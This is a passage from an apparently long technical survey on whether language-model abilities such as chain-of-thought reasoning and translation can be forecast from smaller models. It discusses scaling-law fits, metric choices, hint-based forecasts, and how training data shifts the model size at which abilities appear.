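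They also proved that errors accumulating over several steps can't explain this acceleration. If success at each step follows the formula, success on the whole problem improves more slowly than the formula predicts, because the hardest step increasingly limits it. They suggest instead that a network may contain two ways of solving the task, one of which improves faster with size and eventually takes over. This fits their curves, but they didn't check whether the networks contain both.

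### Forecasting the gain from chain of thought

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, forecast scores both with and without chain-of-thought prompting. They used public models instead of training their own. From the scores of 77 models on standard tests, they extracted three general measures of ability, which together accounted for about 97% of the variation. They then predicted accuracy on a harder task with an S-shaped curve,

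$$\text{accuracy} \approx \sigma(\beta_1 S_1 + \beta_2 S_2 + \beta_3 S_3 + \alpha), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where $S_1$ to $S_3$ are a model's three ability measures and the other constants come from the fit.

For GSM8K, one curve was fitted to scores for direct answering and another to scores for chain-of-thought prompting with eight worked examples. The ability measures used to predict these scores excluded GSM8K itself. The curves were fitted to 47 models trained with up to 8.4 × 10²² FLOPs and tested on 30 models above that level. They predicted the larger models' scores fairly accurately under both prompts, and more accurately than curves based on model size or training computation. Chain-of-thought scores depended more on general knowledge and programming ability than direct-answering scores did.

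This result is evidence that researchers can predict how much chain-of-thought prompting will help larger models. It doesn't show that they could have predicted the first gains, because Ruan and colleagues divided the models by training computation, not by whether the prompting helped them. The smaller group may therefore include models that already benefited.

Their formula also requires the large model's own scores on the standard tests, which aren't available until the model exists. To forecast earlier, a developer would have to extrapolate those scores too. This may be feasible, because the researchers found that the main ability measure rises linearly with the logarithm of computation within each model family.

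In May 2024, they published fitted formulas that predict performance on particular tasks from a model's general ability. Four months later, they checked the predictions on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The predictions held up on four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including word unscrambling and three-digit subtraction. On the arithmetic tasks, the researchers had to fit the formulas only to models below a quarter of the usual computation limit, because many models under the usual limit were already nearly perfect.

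### Moving the threshold with fine-tuning

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) took models that scored at or near chance on a task and fine-tuned them, meaning they trained the finished models further on examples of that task. After fine-tuning, scores started to rise at a higher loss, meaning in weaker models, and using more examples moved this point to even weaker models.

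They therefore fine-tuned small models on different numbers of examples and recorded where scores began to rise. If $D$ is the number of examples, the loss at that point follows

$$E(D) = k \,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C,$$

with constants $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$. To forecast the threshold for a model without fine-tuning, they set $D$ to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

They fitted the formula to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and tested it on models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tasks, the forecast threshold was within 0.1 of the true loss. They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early a forecast could succeed. It could succeed with up to 4.3 times less computation for MMLU, 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for a grammar test and 1.9 for a commonsense test.

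These forecasts were all backtests, and the result for GSM8K is somewhat unreliable. One forecast failed even though another based on less computation succeeded, and three of the checkpoints had technically passed the threshold, though they scored under 3%. The forecasts also cover only when scores will start to rise, not how high they will go.

Still, a fourfold lead is better than Wei's pessimistic case, and the method doesn't require a smooth metric. That matters because performance on MMLU and the commonsense test stayed flat and then rose even when Snell and colleagues measured the probability of the right answer.

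The three LLaMA 2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, solved at most 0.16% of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. Snell and colleagues estimated that a LLaMA 2 model would need about 325 billion parameters before its scores began to rise, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger LLaMA 2 model to test this on. The loss at which they predicted the rise would begin was only about 0.15 below that of the 70-billion model, so a small error in the predicted loss could greatly change the estimated size.

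### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that smoother metrics make progress more predictable. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), they and six others, including Schoelkopf, investigated why forecasts of multiple-choice scores still failed. They traced the difficulty to the incorrect answer choices.

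Much of a model's probability can go to tokens that aren't among the options, so researchers usually keep only the options' probabilities and rescale them to add up to 1. The right option's rescaled probability therefore also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Here are two imaginary models answering the same question.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Original probability of the right option | 0.04 | 0.08 |
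| Original probabilities of the three wrong options | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.10, 0.01, 0.01 |
| Probability of the right option after rescaling | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 |

The larger model gives the right option twice the probability that the smaller model does, but its Brier score is worse and its answer is wrong. Someone who correctly predicted the doubling would still have got the score wrong.

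Schaeffer and colleagues calculated how closely the results on each question followed training computation, across five model families and twelve benchmarks. On one set of science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions using the original log-probability of the right option, but for only 40% after rescaling. Accuracy followed computation even less closely. Averaging over many questions doesn't fix this, because extra probability on a wrong option can change an answer, and changes on other questions may not cancel it out.

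The Brier score didn't restore predictability either. The 2023 paper had used it to remove jumps from LaMDA's multiple-choice results, so a metric can smooth a curve without making it much easier to forecast. The 2024 study suggests forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question, but leaves open whether that would work. Word problems and translations don't have this problem in the same form, because the model writes its own answer.

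### Word problems and mixed results since 2025

In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) studied written answers. They had the Pythia models attempt 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from a harder mathematics benchmark, many times each. They fitted a power law to the negative logarithm of the pass rate, much as OpenAI had done. They then used checkpoints trained with less compute to predict the pass rate of the one trained with the most, a 12-billion-parameter model that took about 2.2 × 10²² FLOPs.

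Forecasts of success on GSM8K, in one attempt or within 100, became reliable once the fit included checkpoints trained with about 1/100 of the target model's compute or more. The error then levelled off at around 10% of the negative logarithm of the pass rate. If the true pass rate is 3%, for example, an error of that size would put the forecast at about 2.1% or 4.3%. With only smaller checkpoints, both the forecasts and the fitted constants were unreliable.

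The study also measures the average probability that models of different sizes assign to a reference solution, which the earlier work on reasoning steps did not. This probability tracked the GSM8K pass rate more closely than computation did, and the fitted relation stayed stable even when the fit used only models with about 100,000 times less computation than the target. But it didn't produce clearly better forecasts. To use it before training a large model, a developer would also have to predict the probability that the model will assign to the solutions.

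Other studies disagree about how often such forecasts work. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that task scores closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases, and that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports a simple power law for the logarithm of accuracy in 130 experiments on twelve benchmarks, with models of up to 17 billion parameters.

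Both results may be right, because the 130 experiments first kept the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed and then extended the law to other ratios. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes the same division in the wider literature, where controlled experiments show simple trends that often break down across models trained in different ways. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still calls reliable forecasting of task scores a challenge.

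### Giving small models part of the solution

The longest successful forecast for word problems comes from van Adrichem and colleagues. They made GSM8K easier by giving models hints, so that even the weakest would solve some problems. One kind of hint is the beginning of a worked solution, and another is the solution with some words hidden. In a third method, a stronger model that is given the solution influences each token the weaker model writes.

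Accuracy rose smoothly with the strength of the hint. More help had much the same effect as a larger model, so the researchers could describe both with one curve. Apart from limits for the lowest and highest scores, it is

$$\text{accuracy} \approx \sigma(\beta_1 \log_{10} C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3),$$

where $C$ is training computation and $H$ is the strength of the hint. If $\beta_1$ is 2 and $\beta_2$ is 4, for example, a hint of strength 0.5 is worth as much as ten times the computation. The researchers fit the curve to small models with hints, then set $H$ to zero to forecast how a large model will do without them.

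They tested this on Delphi, a series of models that differ mainly in scale. Without hints from the stronger model, every Delphi model trained with less than 10²² FLOPs solved only 0.5% to 2% of the problems. They used the scores that models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs got with hints to forecast the score of a model trained with 10²³ FLOPs, 1,000 times as much. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the actual score, 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models' scores without hints gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10²² FLOPs only reduced the error to 12 points.

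The forecast depended on training several copies of most models with different random seeds. With one copy per size, the average error over nine choices of small models rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that a single run can be misleading about where an ability appears. The method also requires a correct worked solution to every problem and, in this version, a suitable stronger model. It would be hard to use for an ability that no model yet has.

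A successful forecast of this kind is technically consistent with Wei and colleagues' definition, which rules out only forecasts that extrapolate the smaller models' scores. Extrapolating from the ordinary curve did fail. But the successful forecast contradicts the stronger idea that small models contain no usable information about what larger ones will do.

This was also a backtest. None of these studies started with models scoring at the floor, recorded a forecast for a much larger model before it existed, and then found that the forecast was right.

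### Forecasts of translation quality

None of these forecasting studies includes a translation task. The closest work is on dedicated translation systems. Ghorbani and colleagues used one formula to predict the loss of some networks larger than those it was fitted to, and found another linking loss to BLEU. Together the formulas form the two-step method, but they apply to systems that already translated well. Isik and colleagues found that the link between loss and quality can also fail when the training text doesn't suit the task.

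GPT-3's published scores allow a rough check of whether smaller models' results predict a larger model's performance on prompted translation. With 64 examples in the prompt, a straight line fitted to the scores of the five models from 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, plotted against the logarithm of size, predicts that the 175-billion-parameter model would score about 52 BLEU from Romanian to English and 36 from English to German. It actually scored 40 and 30. The line correctly predicts improvement but overestimates it, whereas an unforeseen jump would have put the scores above the line.

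When the models were given only an instruction, the four smallest had flat scores in both translation directions. A line through those scores would predict about 3 BLEU for the next larger model in each direction, far below what it scored.

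## Model size or training data

Researchers who use small models to forecast a larger model's abilities assume that the larger model will get much the same training. If the training changes, the size at which an ability appears may change too. This suggests a position between emergence and the metric explanation. On this view, step-by-step reasoning and translation are real abilities, but the model sizes at which people first saw them depend more on how developers trained the models than on what models of that size can learn.

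Wei and colleagues wrote in 2022 that better data might lower the scale at which an ability emerges, and their survey contains an example. Fine-tuning LaMDA-type models on many tasks phrased as instructions hurt performance on new tasks in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and helped only at about 68 billion. Shortly afterwards, Sanh and colleagues got the same kind of instruction-following from smaller models with a different design, T5.

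Training can change the model size at which an ability appears without removing the threshold. To show that size doesn't matter, researchers would have to find that even very small models improve steadily with the right training.

### Training on the steps

The most extreme comparison is still the one in the survey's list, between word problems with prompting at 68 billion parameters and eight-digit addition with training at 40 million parameters. Training computation differs by a factor of about 1,500, almost as much as model size.

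Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) reported the addition result in *Show Your Work*. They called the space for intermediate results a scratchpad. For 29 + 57, a model might write on the scratchpad that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, and then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8. The researchers also trained models to work through computer programs this way.

Wei and colleagues suggest one reason size might matter for such tasks. A problem with many sequential steps may need a network with at least a proportional number of layers. If so, a scratchpad should help small networks most, because it spreads the steps over many tokens instead of many layers. But even after training to use a scratchpad, LaMDA models below 40 million parameters didn't benefit from it.

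Fu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning*, made a fairer comparison by training small models on word problems instead of addition. They used OpenAI's code-davinci-002 to generate 40 solutions to each of about 7,000 GSM8K training questions, kept the roughly 130,000 that reached the right answer, and trained four FlanT5 models on these. FlanT5 is a version of T5 that Google had already fine-tuned on instructions, including some with worked reasoning.

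To see what the models lost, Fu and colleagues also tested them on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 26 difficult and varied tasks. All scores in the table are for chain-of-thought prompting.

| FlanT5 parameters | GSM8K before (%) | GSM8K after (%) | BIG-Bench Hard before (%) | BIG-Bench Hard after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 3.0 | 13.4 | 25.9 | 0.1 |
| 760 million | 6.9 | 20.2 | 30.9 | 0.3 |
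| 3 billion | 13.5 | 22.4 | 35.8 | 0.0 |
| 11 billion | 16.1 | 27.1 | 41.8 | 0.0 |

After training, the smallest model did nearly as well on GSM8K as LaMDA with 137 billion parameters, which had scored 14.3%.

The change in the curve is clearest in the plain T5 models, which had no instruction training. On a separate set of GSM8K problems, the models with 250 million, 760 million and 3 billion parameters scored 1.8%, 0.85% and 0.73% before training. Those scores look like the flat part of an emergence curve. After training, the same models scored 14.2%, 16.2% and 20.6%.

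Fu and colleagues describe the new curves as log-linear, meaning that multiplying model size by a given factor adds about the same number of points each time. They conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning "might not be an emergent ability". The curves are only roughly log-linear, since FlanT5 gained 6.8 points from the first threefold increase in size and only 2.2 from the next fourfold increase. But they no longer have a flat stretch, at least down to 250 million parameters.

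Most of the gains carried over to three other arithmetic benchmarks, so they weren't just memorised GSM8K answers. On MultiArith, for example, the smallest FlanT5 model's score rose from 7.0% to 29.7%. The exception was the 11-billion-parameter model, whose score fell slightly on one of the three.

The loss on BIG-Bench Hard is a stronger objection to the conclusion. The trained models could no longer use a chain of thought on other kinds of task, whereas Wei and colleagues described general models that reason on many tasks after seeing a few examples. The small models also learned from solutions that a much larger model had written. Fu and colleagues point out that people could have written the solutions, but the experiment doesn't show that small models would learn to reason this way from ordinary text.

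Their results also bear on Wei's argument that writing out steps harms small models and helps large ones. On BIG-Bench Hard, before the extra training, chain-of-thought prompting changed FlanT5's scores relative to direct answering by +1.7, +0.6, −4.1 and −5.6 points, from the smallest model to the largest. LaMDA showed the opposite pattern. The differences are modest, but they suggest that whether the steps help depends on training as well as size. The steps did help much larger models of other families, adding 5.6 points in PaLM with about 60 billion parameters and 17.3 in code-davinci-002.

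### Reasoning models under two billion parameters

Developers now routinely train small models on long worked solutions. In *MobileLLM-R1*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2025) at Meta built three models small enough to run on a phone. They trained each on about 4.2 trillion tokens, with a large share of mathematics and code, and then on millions of worked solutions. MATH500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems, mostly harder than those in GSM8K.

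| Parameters | GSM8K before worked solutions, 8 examples in prompt (%) | GSM8K after, no examples (%) | MATH500 before, 4 examples in prompt (%) | MATH500 after, no examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 16.3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 6.2 |
| 360 million | 39.4 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 28.4 |
| 950 million | 61.6 | 67.5 | 26.8 | 74.0 |

Even before the worked solutions, the 140-million-parameter model did better on GSM8K than LaMDA, which has 137 billion parameters. The 950-million-parameter model did better than the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, which had scored 56.9%. Models therefore do not always need 100 billion parameters to solve such problems.

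The threshold has fallen less in computation than in parameters, because these small models were trained on much more text than PaLM was. By the usual estimate of six FLOPs per parameter per token, training the largest MobileLLM-R1 model took about 2.4 × 10²² FLOPs, roughly a hundredth of what PaLM took, although PaLM has 570 times as many parameters. The estimate leaves out the computation for the larger models used to train it. For part of their training, the small models were trained to match the token probabilities of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

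The comparison with PaLM is also biased in favor of the small models, because the Meta researchers included GSM8K's training problems in the last training stage before the worked solutions. These problems and training questions from seven other benchmarks made up about 1% of that stage's data. Still, the result shows how much training matters at a given size, since Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models with 1.0 to 1.2 billion parameters scored 6.8% and 2.4% under the same prompt.

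AIME24, the set of competition problems, gives a similar comparison with size held constant. Among three models with 1.54 billion parameters each, an ordinary Qwen2.5 model scored 2.5%, while two models trained on long reasoning traces scored 29.1% and 49.7%.

Changing the training data can also make a model's loss drop sharply, even when its size stays the same. The researchers tracked perplexity on GSM8K, which is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, throughout training. It dropped sharply early in the second phase of pretraining, when they raised the share of one mathematical web collection from 7% to 23% and added others. If a developer trains larger models on a different mixture or amount of text, as Google did with the amount for LaMDA, some of the apparent effect of size may come from the text.

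Small models may still have their own threshold. After training on worked solutions, GSM8K scores fell for the two smaller MobileLLM-R1 models and rose for the largest. This resembles the 2022 pattern, but in models about a hundredth of the size. However, the models were tested with eight solved examples in the prompt before this training and none afterwards, so the change in prompt may explain part of the fall. MATH500 scores rose at all three sizes, by 1.6, 15.0 and 47.2 points. Zhao and colleagues list no AIME scores for models below 400 million parameters, because those models don't produce reliable ones.

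In a cleaner comparison, the researchers trained several models for one pass over the same worked solutions. Their own three models scored 3.7%, 23.8% and 68.5% on GSM8K, from smallest to largest. Three SmolLM2 models, which had weaker earlier training, scored 1.6% at 135 million parameters, 7.4% at 360 million and 50.5% at 1.7 billion. At around 360 million parameters, better earlier training tripled the score, but size still made a very large difference within each family.

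The choice of metric could explain why the scores rise so steeply. If every problem took four steps, the three MobileLLM-R1 scores would imply step accuracies of about 0.44, 0.70 and 0.91, which rise nearly linearly with the logarithm of model size. The researchers didn't report scores for direct answering, so their results can't show the model size at which writing out steps begins to help.

They also tried reinforcement learning on the 950-million-parameter model without the worked solutions. It reached 57.0% on GSM8K, about 10 points below the version that learned from larger models' solutions. They suggest that small models are better at imitating good reasoning than at discovering it. If that is right, the low threshold for solving word problems depends partly on the existence of larger models. Imitation also matters to the dispute over pass@$k$, because it can give a small model solutions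 it would rarely produce itself.

### Translations in PaLM's training text

For translation, the most important training data is parallel text, which is text that appears alongside its translation. PaLM's developers did not deliberately include any in its training data. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster looked for parallel text that had been included by accident.

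They labelled the language of each token in the training data and picked out passages that contained both English and one of 44 other languages. They then compared sentences within each passage to find likely translations. About 1.4% of passages were bilingual, and 0.34% contained at least one translated sentence. These passages yielded more than 30 million sentence pairs, with at least thousands for every language, including Bengali, the language in Google's disputed claim.

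These pairs are good enough to learn from. When the researchers trained an ordinary French-to-English translation system on 3.3 million of them, it scored 37.3 BLEU, compared with 38.1 for the same number of pairs from a standard translation dataset.

The training text also affected which prompts worked. The researchers found that many translations in the data were labelled in their own language, such as "Français:" before a French sentence, while the usual test prompt uses English labels, such as "French:". With no examples in the prompt, switching to the native label raised PaLM's average ChrF score for translating out of English from 31.1 to 45.0, and the share of outputs in the right language from 69% to 97%. With five examples, the label made no difference. This supports the earlier interpretation of GPT-3's jump, that scores without examples depend heavily on whether the prompt gets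 the model to translate at all.

The researchers trained smaller versions of PaLM, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, to test how much its ability to translate depends on the accidental translations. They replaced one kind of text at a time with other text, keeping the total amount the same for every model. The table shows average BLEU for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English with no examples in the prompt.

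| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| Without translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| Without any bilingual text | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Translations made up only 0.5% of the training examples, yet removing them cut the smaller model's score by more than half. The larger model's score fell by less than two points. With five examples in the prompt, the larger model's score fell by three points and the smaller model's by about six.

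In the table, the larger model scores about twice as much as the smaller one when both are trained on all the text. When they are trained on English text alone, the score rises from 1.1 for the smaller model to 17.3 for the larger one, and someone who saw only that row might call translation an emergent ability. The apparent threshold therefore depends on the training text. The results also suggest that size matters, because the larger model learned to translate with far less help from the data.

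The English-only result calls for some caution because the researchers' filters missed some foreign text, and the larger model could translate only from languages written in the Latin alphabet. The model may have learned from the foreign text that remained, or from words that those languages share with English.

Even with all the text, scores stayed near zero for 29 languages with relatively little training text, where the two models averaged 0.3 and 2.6 BLEU into English. On a graph, translation from these languages would start at a larger model size than translation from French. The study tested only two sizes, too few to show whether any of these curves has a sharp bend.

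### Adding and removing parallel text

In more recent experiments, translation again depended on parallel text in particular. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026), removing all bilingual documents lowered the average BLEU score over six translation directions from 22.3 to 9.8. Restoring only the parallel documents, which were 10 to 17% of the bilingual ones, raised it to 20.2. Restoring only the documents in which writers switch between languages, which were a much larger share, raised it to just 12.4.

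A low BLEU score can mean that a model wrote in the wrong language or that it translated badly, and the same study measured these effects separately. For English to German, removing the bilingual documents cut the share of outputs in German from 87% to 44%. It also lowered the score of the outputs that were in German from 25.1 to 18.5 BLEU. Models therefore seem to learn from parallel text both which language to write in and how to translate into it.

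*OpenSeal* (2026) reports a similar result from further training an existing model on Southeast Asian languages. It compares training on sentences paired with their translations to training that replaces the translations with unrelated text in the same languages. The replacement lowered the translation score from 31.1 to 22.0 out of English and from 38.0 to 23.2 into English, but made no significant difference on two multilingual reasoning tests. The sentence pairs therefore helped largely with translation, and more text in each language did not provide the same benefit.

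The order and layout of the training text matter too. *Just Go Parallel* (2025) found, in experiments with English, Chinese and Indonesian, that parallel text helped more in a second stage of training than when mixed in from the start. *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (2026) reports a gain from putting each document next to its translation in the first stage and then continuing with ordinary pretraining. The gain appeared in models trained from scratch on about 200 billion tokens, with the amount of training held equal.

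*Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) offers evidence that, in the training run it examines, a burst of translations in the data can't explain a sudden improvement in translation. The researchers searched the training text at 51 of 200 checkpoints and found that the rate of parallel sentences was low and steady. It averaged 1.61% for English and Spanish and 0.98% for English and Chinese, and for every pair it typically varied by less than a tenth of its average. The order in the title, copying and then translating, also fits earlier findings that early systems copied some sentences when translating between language pairs they hadn't seen in training.

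### Unseen pairs without a larger network

Dedicated translation systems are the clearest case of an ability improving without any increase in model size. Their ability to translate unseen language pairs was always attributed to training, and it proved easy to gain and lose.

Arivazhagan, Bapna and colleagues (2019), in *The Missing Ingredient in Zero-Shot Neural Machine Translation*, trained a network to translate between English and German and between English and French, then tested it on translation between German and French. When translating German into French, it produced French only 60% of the time and otherwise mostly copied the German or wrote English. On sentences where it used the right language, it scored only 0.5 points below pivot translation in one direction and 2.7 in the other.

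They then added a term to the training loss:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{translation loss} + \lambda\,\Omega.$$

In one version, $\Omega$ decreases as the encoder's representations of a sentence and its English translation become more similar, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. The network therefore learns to represent a German sentence much as it represents the English one, which it can already translate into French. A few thousand more training steps were enough.

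| Training | German to French (BLEU) | French to German (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.0 | 11.8 |
| With stronger dropout | 21.6 | 13.2 |
| With the added term | 25.9 | 20.2 |
| Pivot translation | 26.3 | 20.2 |

The added term closed nearly all of the gap to pivot translation with the same network and sentence pairs. Scores for the trained language pairs hardly changed.

The dropout row shows the opposite of an ordinary size threshold, because translation of the unseen pairs improved when the network's capacity was restricted. Arivazhagan and colleagues restricted it by increasing dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so limits how much it can rely on any of them. The trained pairs lost about 2.5 to 3 points. The researchers' explanation is that a network with spare capacity can handle each language separately, and so never has to learn representations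 that the languages share.

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Zero-shot Neural Machine Translation via Ignoring Spurious Correlations*, traced the fault to a shortcut available to Johnson and colleagues' two-direction network, which could ignore the target-language marker and infer the output language from the source. The shortcut causes errors only when the network has to translate a language pair that was absent from its training data.

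This can make the ability disappear as training continues. In one example from Gu and colleagues, a network translating Russian into Chinese produced Chinese at first, then mixed in English words later in training, and finally wrote only English. The result also depended on settings that barely affected performance on the language pairs used in training. When the researchers made each training batch four times larger, the ordinary network soon failed completely at translating French into German.

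They tried two remedies with the same architecture. In one, they trained the decoder for a while with the source sentence blanked out, so that its output language had to depend on the marker. In the other, back-translation, they used networks to generate artificial sentence pairs for the missing directions and trained on those as well. The table gives average BLEU over all unseen pairs.

| Training | European Parliament text: German, Spanish, French | United Nations text: Arabic, Russian, Chinese |
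|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.4 | 15.0 |
| Decoder trained first | 32.6 | 30.6 |
| Decoder trained first, then back-translation | 33.4 | 37.1 |
| Pivot translation | 31.5 | 37.6 |
| Real examples of every pair | 34.4 | 36.8 |

Back-translation weakens the claim that nobody trained the network on these pairs, because it supplies machine-written examples. Training the decoder first avoids this problem, and by itself doubled the score on the United Nations text.

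Training data can still limit translation between unseen language pairs. Dabre and colleagues mention studies in which it worked reasonably well only with large parallel corpora, and another in which it improved as the network learned more languages. But none of these results requires a critical network size.

### The claim that it is all in-context learning

In 2023, Lu and colleagues offered a different explanation for the thresholds, arguing that many abilities called emergent reduce to in-context learning, a model's capacity to pick up a task from its prompt. If so, the jumps on many tasks, including reasoning and translation, reflect a single improvement in how large models use instructions and examples rather than separate new abilities.

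Some evidence supports a common cause. Berti and colleagues describe work by Elhady and colleagues on models whose training contin

ued in a new language. When the training text changed language abruptly, in-context learning collapsed almost entirely within 2,000 steps. The models still learned the new language, but the collapse kept later abilities from appearing. In-context learning is therefore a requirement for those abilities, and training can destroy it without any change in model size.

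However, Berti and colleagues also note that in-context learning needn't improve abruptly. Explaining an ability as in-context learning therefore doesn't settle whether the ability has a threshold, because one would still have to ask whether in-context learning has one.

The 350-million-parameter GPT-3 model translated far better with examples in the prompt than from an instruction alone, so it could use the examples. Yet a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters gained nothing on GSM8K's math word problems from eight worked solutions. In-context learning therefore can't be the only thing the smaller models lacked for word problems.

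Conversely, a model can do step-by-step arithmetic with little in-context learning. When Fu and colleagues trained a model on word problems without examples in the prompt, it got better at solving them that way but gradually lost its ability to use examples. This doesn't refute Lu and colleagues, who were explaining general models without such training.

### How far better training can lower a threshold

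A small extension of Du and colleagues' formula shows why a threshold can move a long way without disappearing. They proposed that an ability appears once the training loss falls below some value $\eta$. A common scaling law makes the loss depend on the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

$$L(N, D) = L_\infty + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

The smallest model with the ability then has

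$$N^* = \left(\frac{A}{\eta - L_\infty - B/D^{\beta}}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $\eta$ is 0.5 above $L_\infty$, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and the size of a model with 1 billion parameters adds 0.4 to its loss.

| Loss from limited data | Room left for loss from limited size | Smallest model with the ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | none |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 16 billion parameters |
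| 0.3 | 0.2 | 4 billion parameters |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 billion parameters |
| 0 | 0.5 | 640 million parameters |

More data lowers the threshold from 16 billion parameters to 1 billion, but even unlimited data can't lower it below 640 million. With too little data, no model is large enough. Better data could change the constants, which this example keeps fixed, so the real minimum may be much lower. But as long as the loss has to fall below a value that a small network can't reach, there is a minimum model size.

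The experiments mostly fit this picture. Small models did far better on word problems after suitable training, though the scratchpad still required a model with 40 million parameters. The smaller PaLM model needed translations in its training data, while the larger one made up for their absence. Fu and colleagues' study shows no minimum model size, but its smallest model, with 250 million parameters, already solved 13% of the problems, so any minimum would be smaller than that.

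Size alone also explains at least one late success. In the Word in Context test, a model has to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given a single example, GPT-3 did no better than chance, even at 175 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues thought the model's design or training objective might be the cause, and suggested a different kind of network. Wei and colleagues point out that PaLM later passed the test without that change. It passed only at 540 billion parameters. The 62-billion-parameter version failed, though it was trained on the same amount of text.
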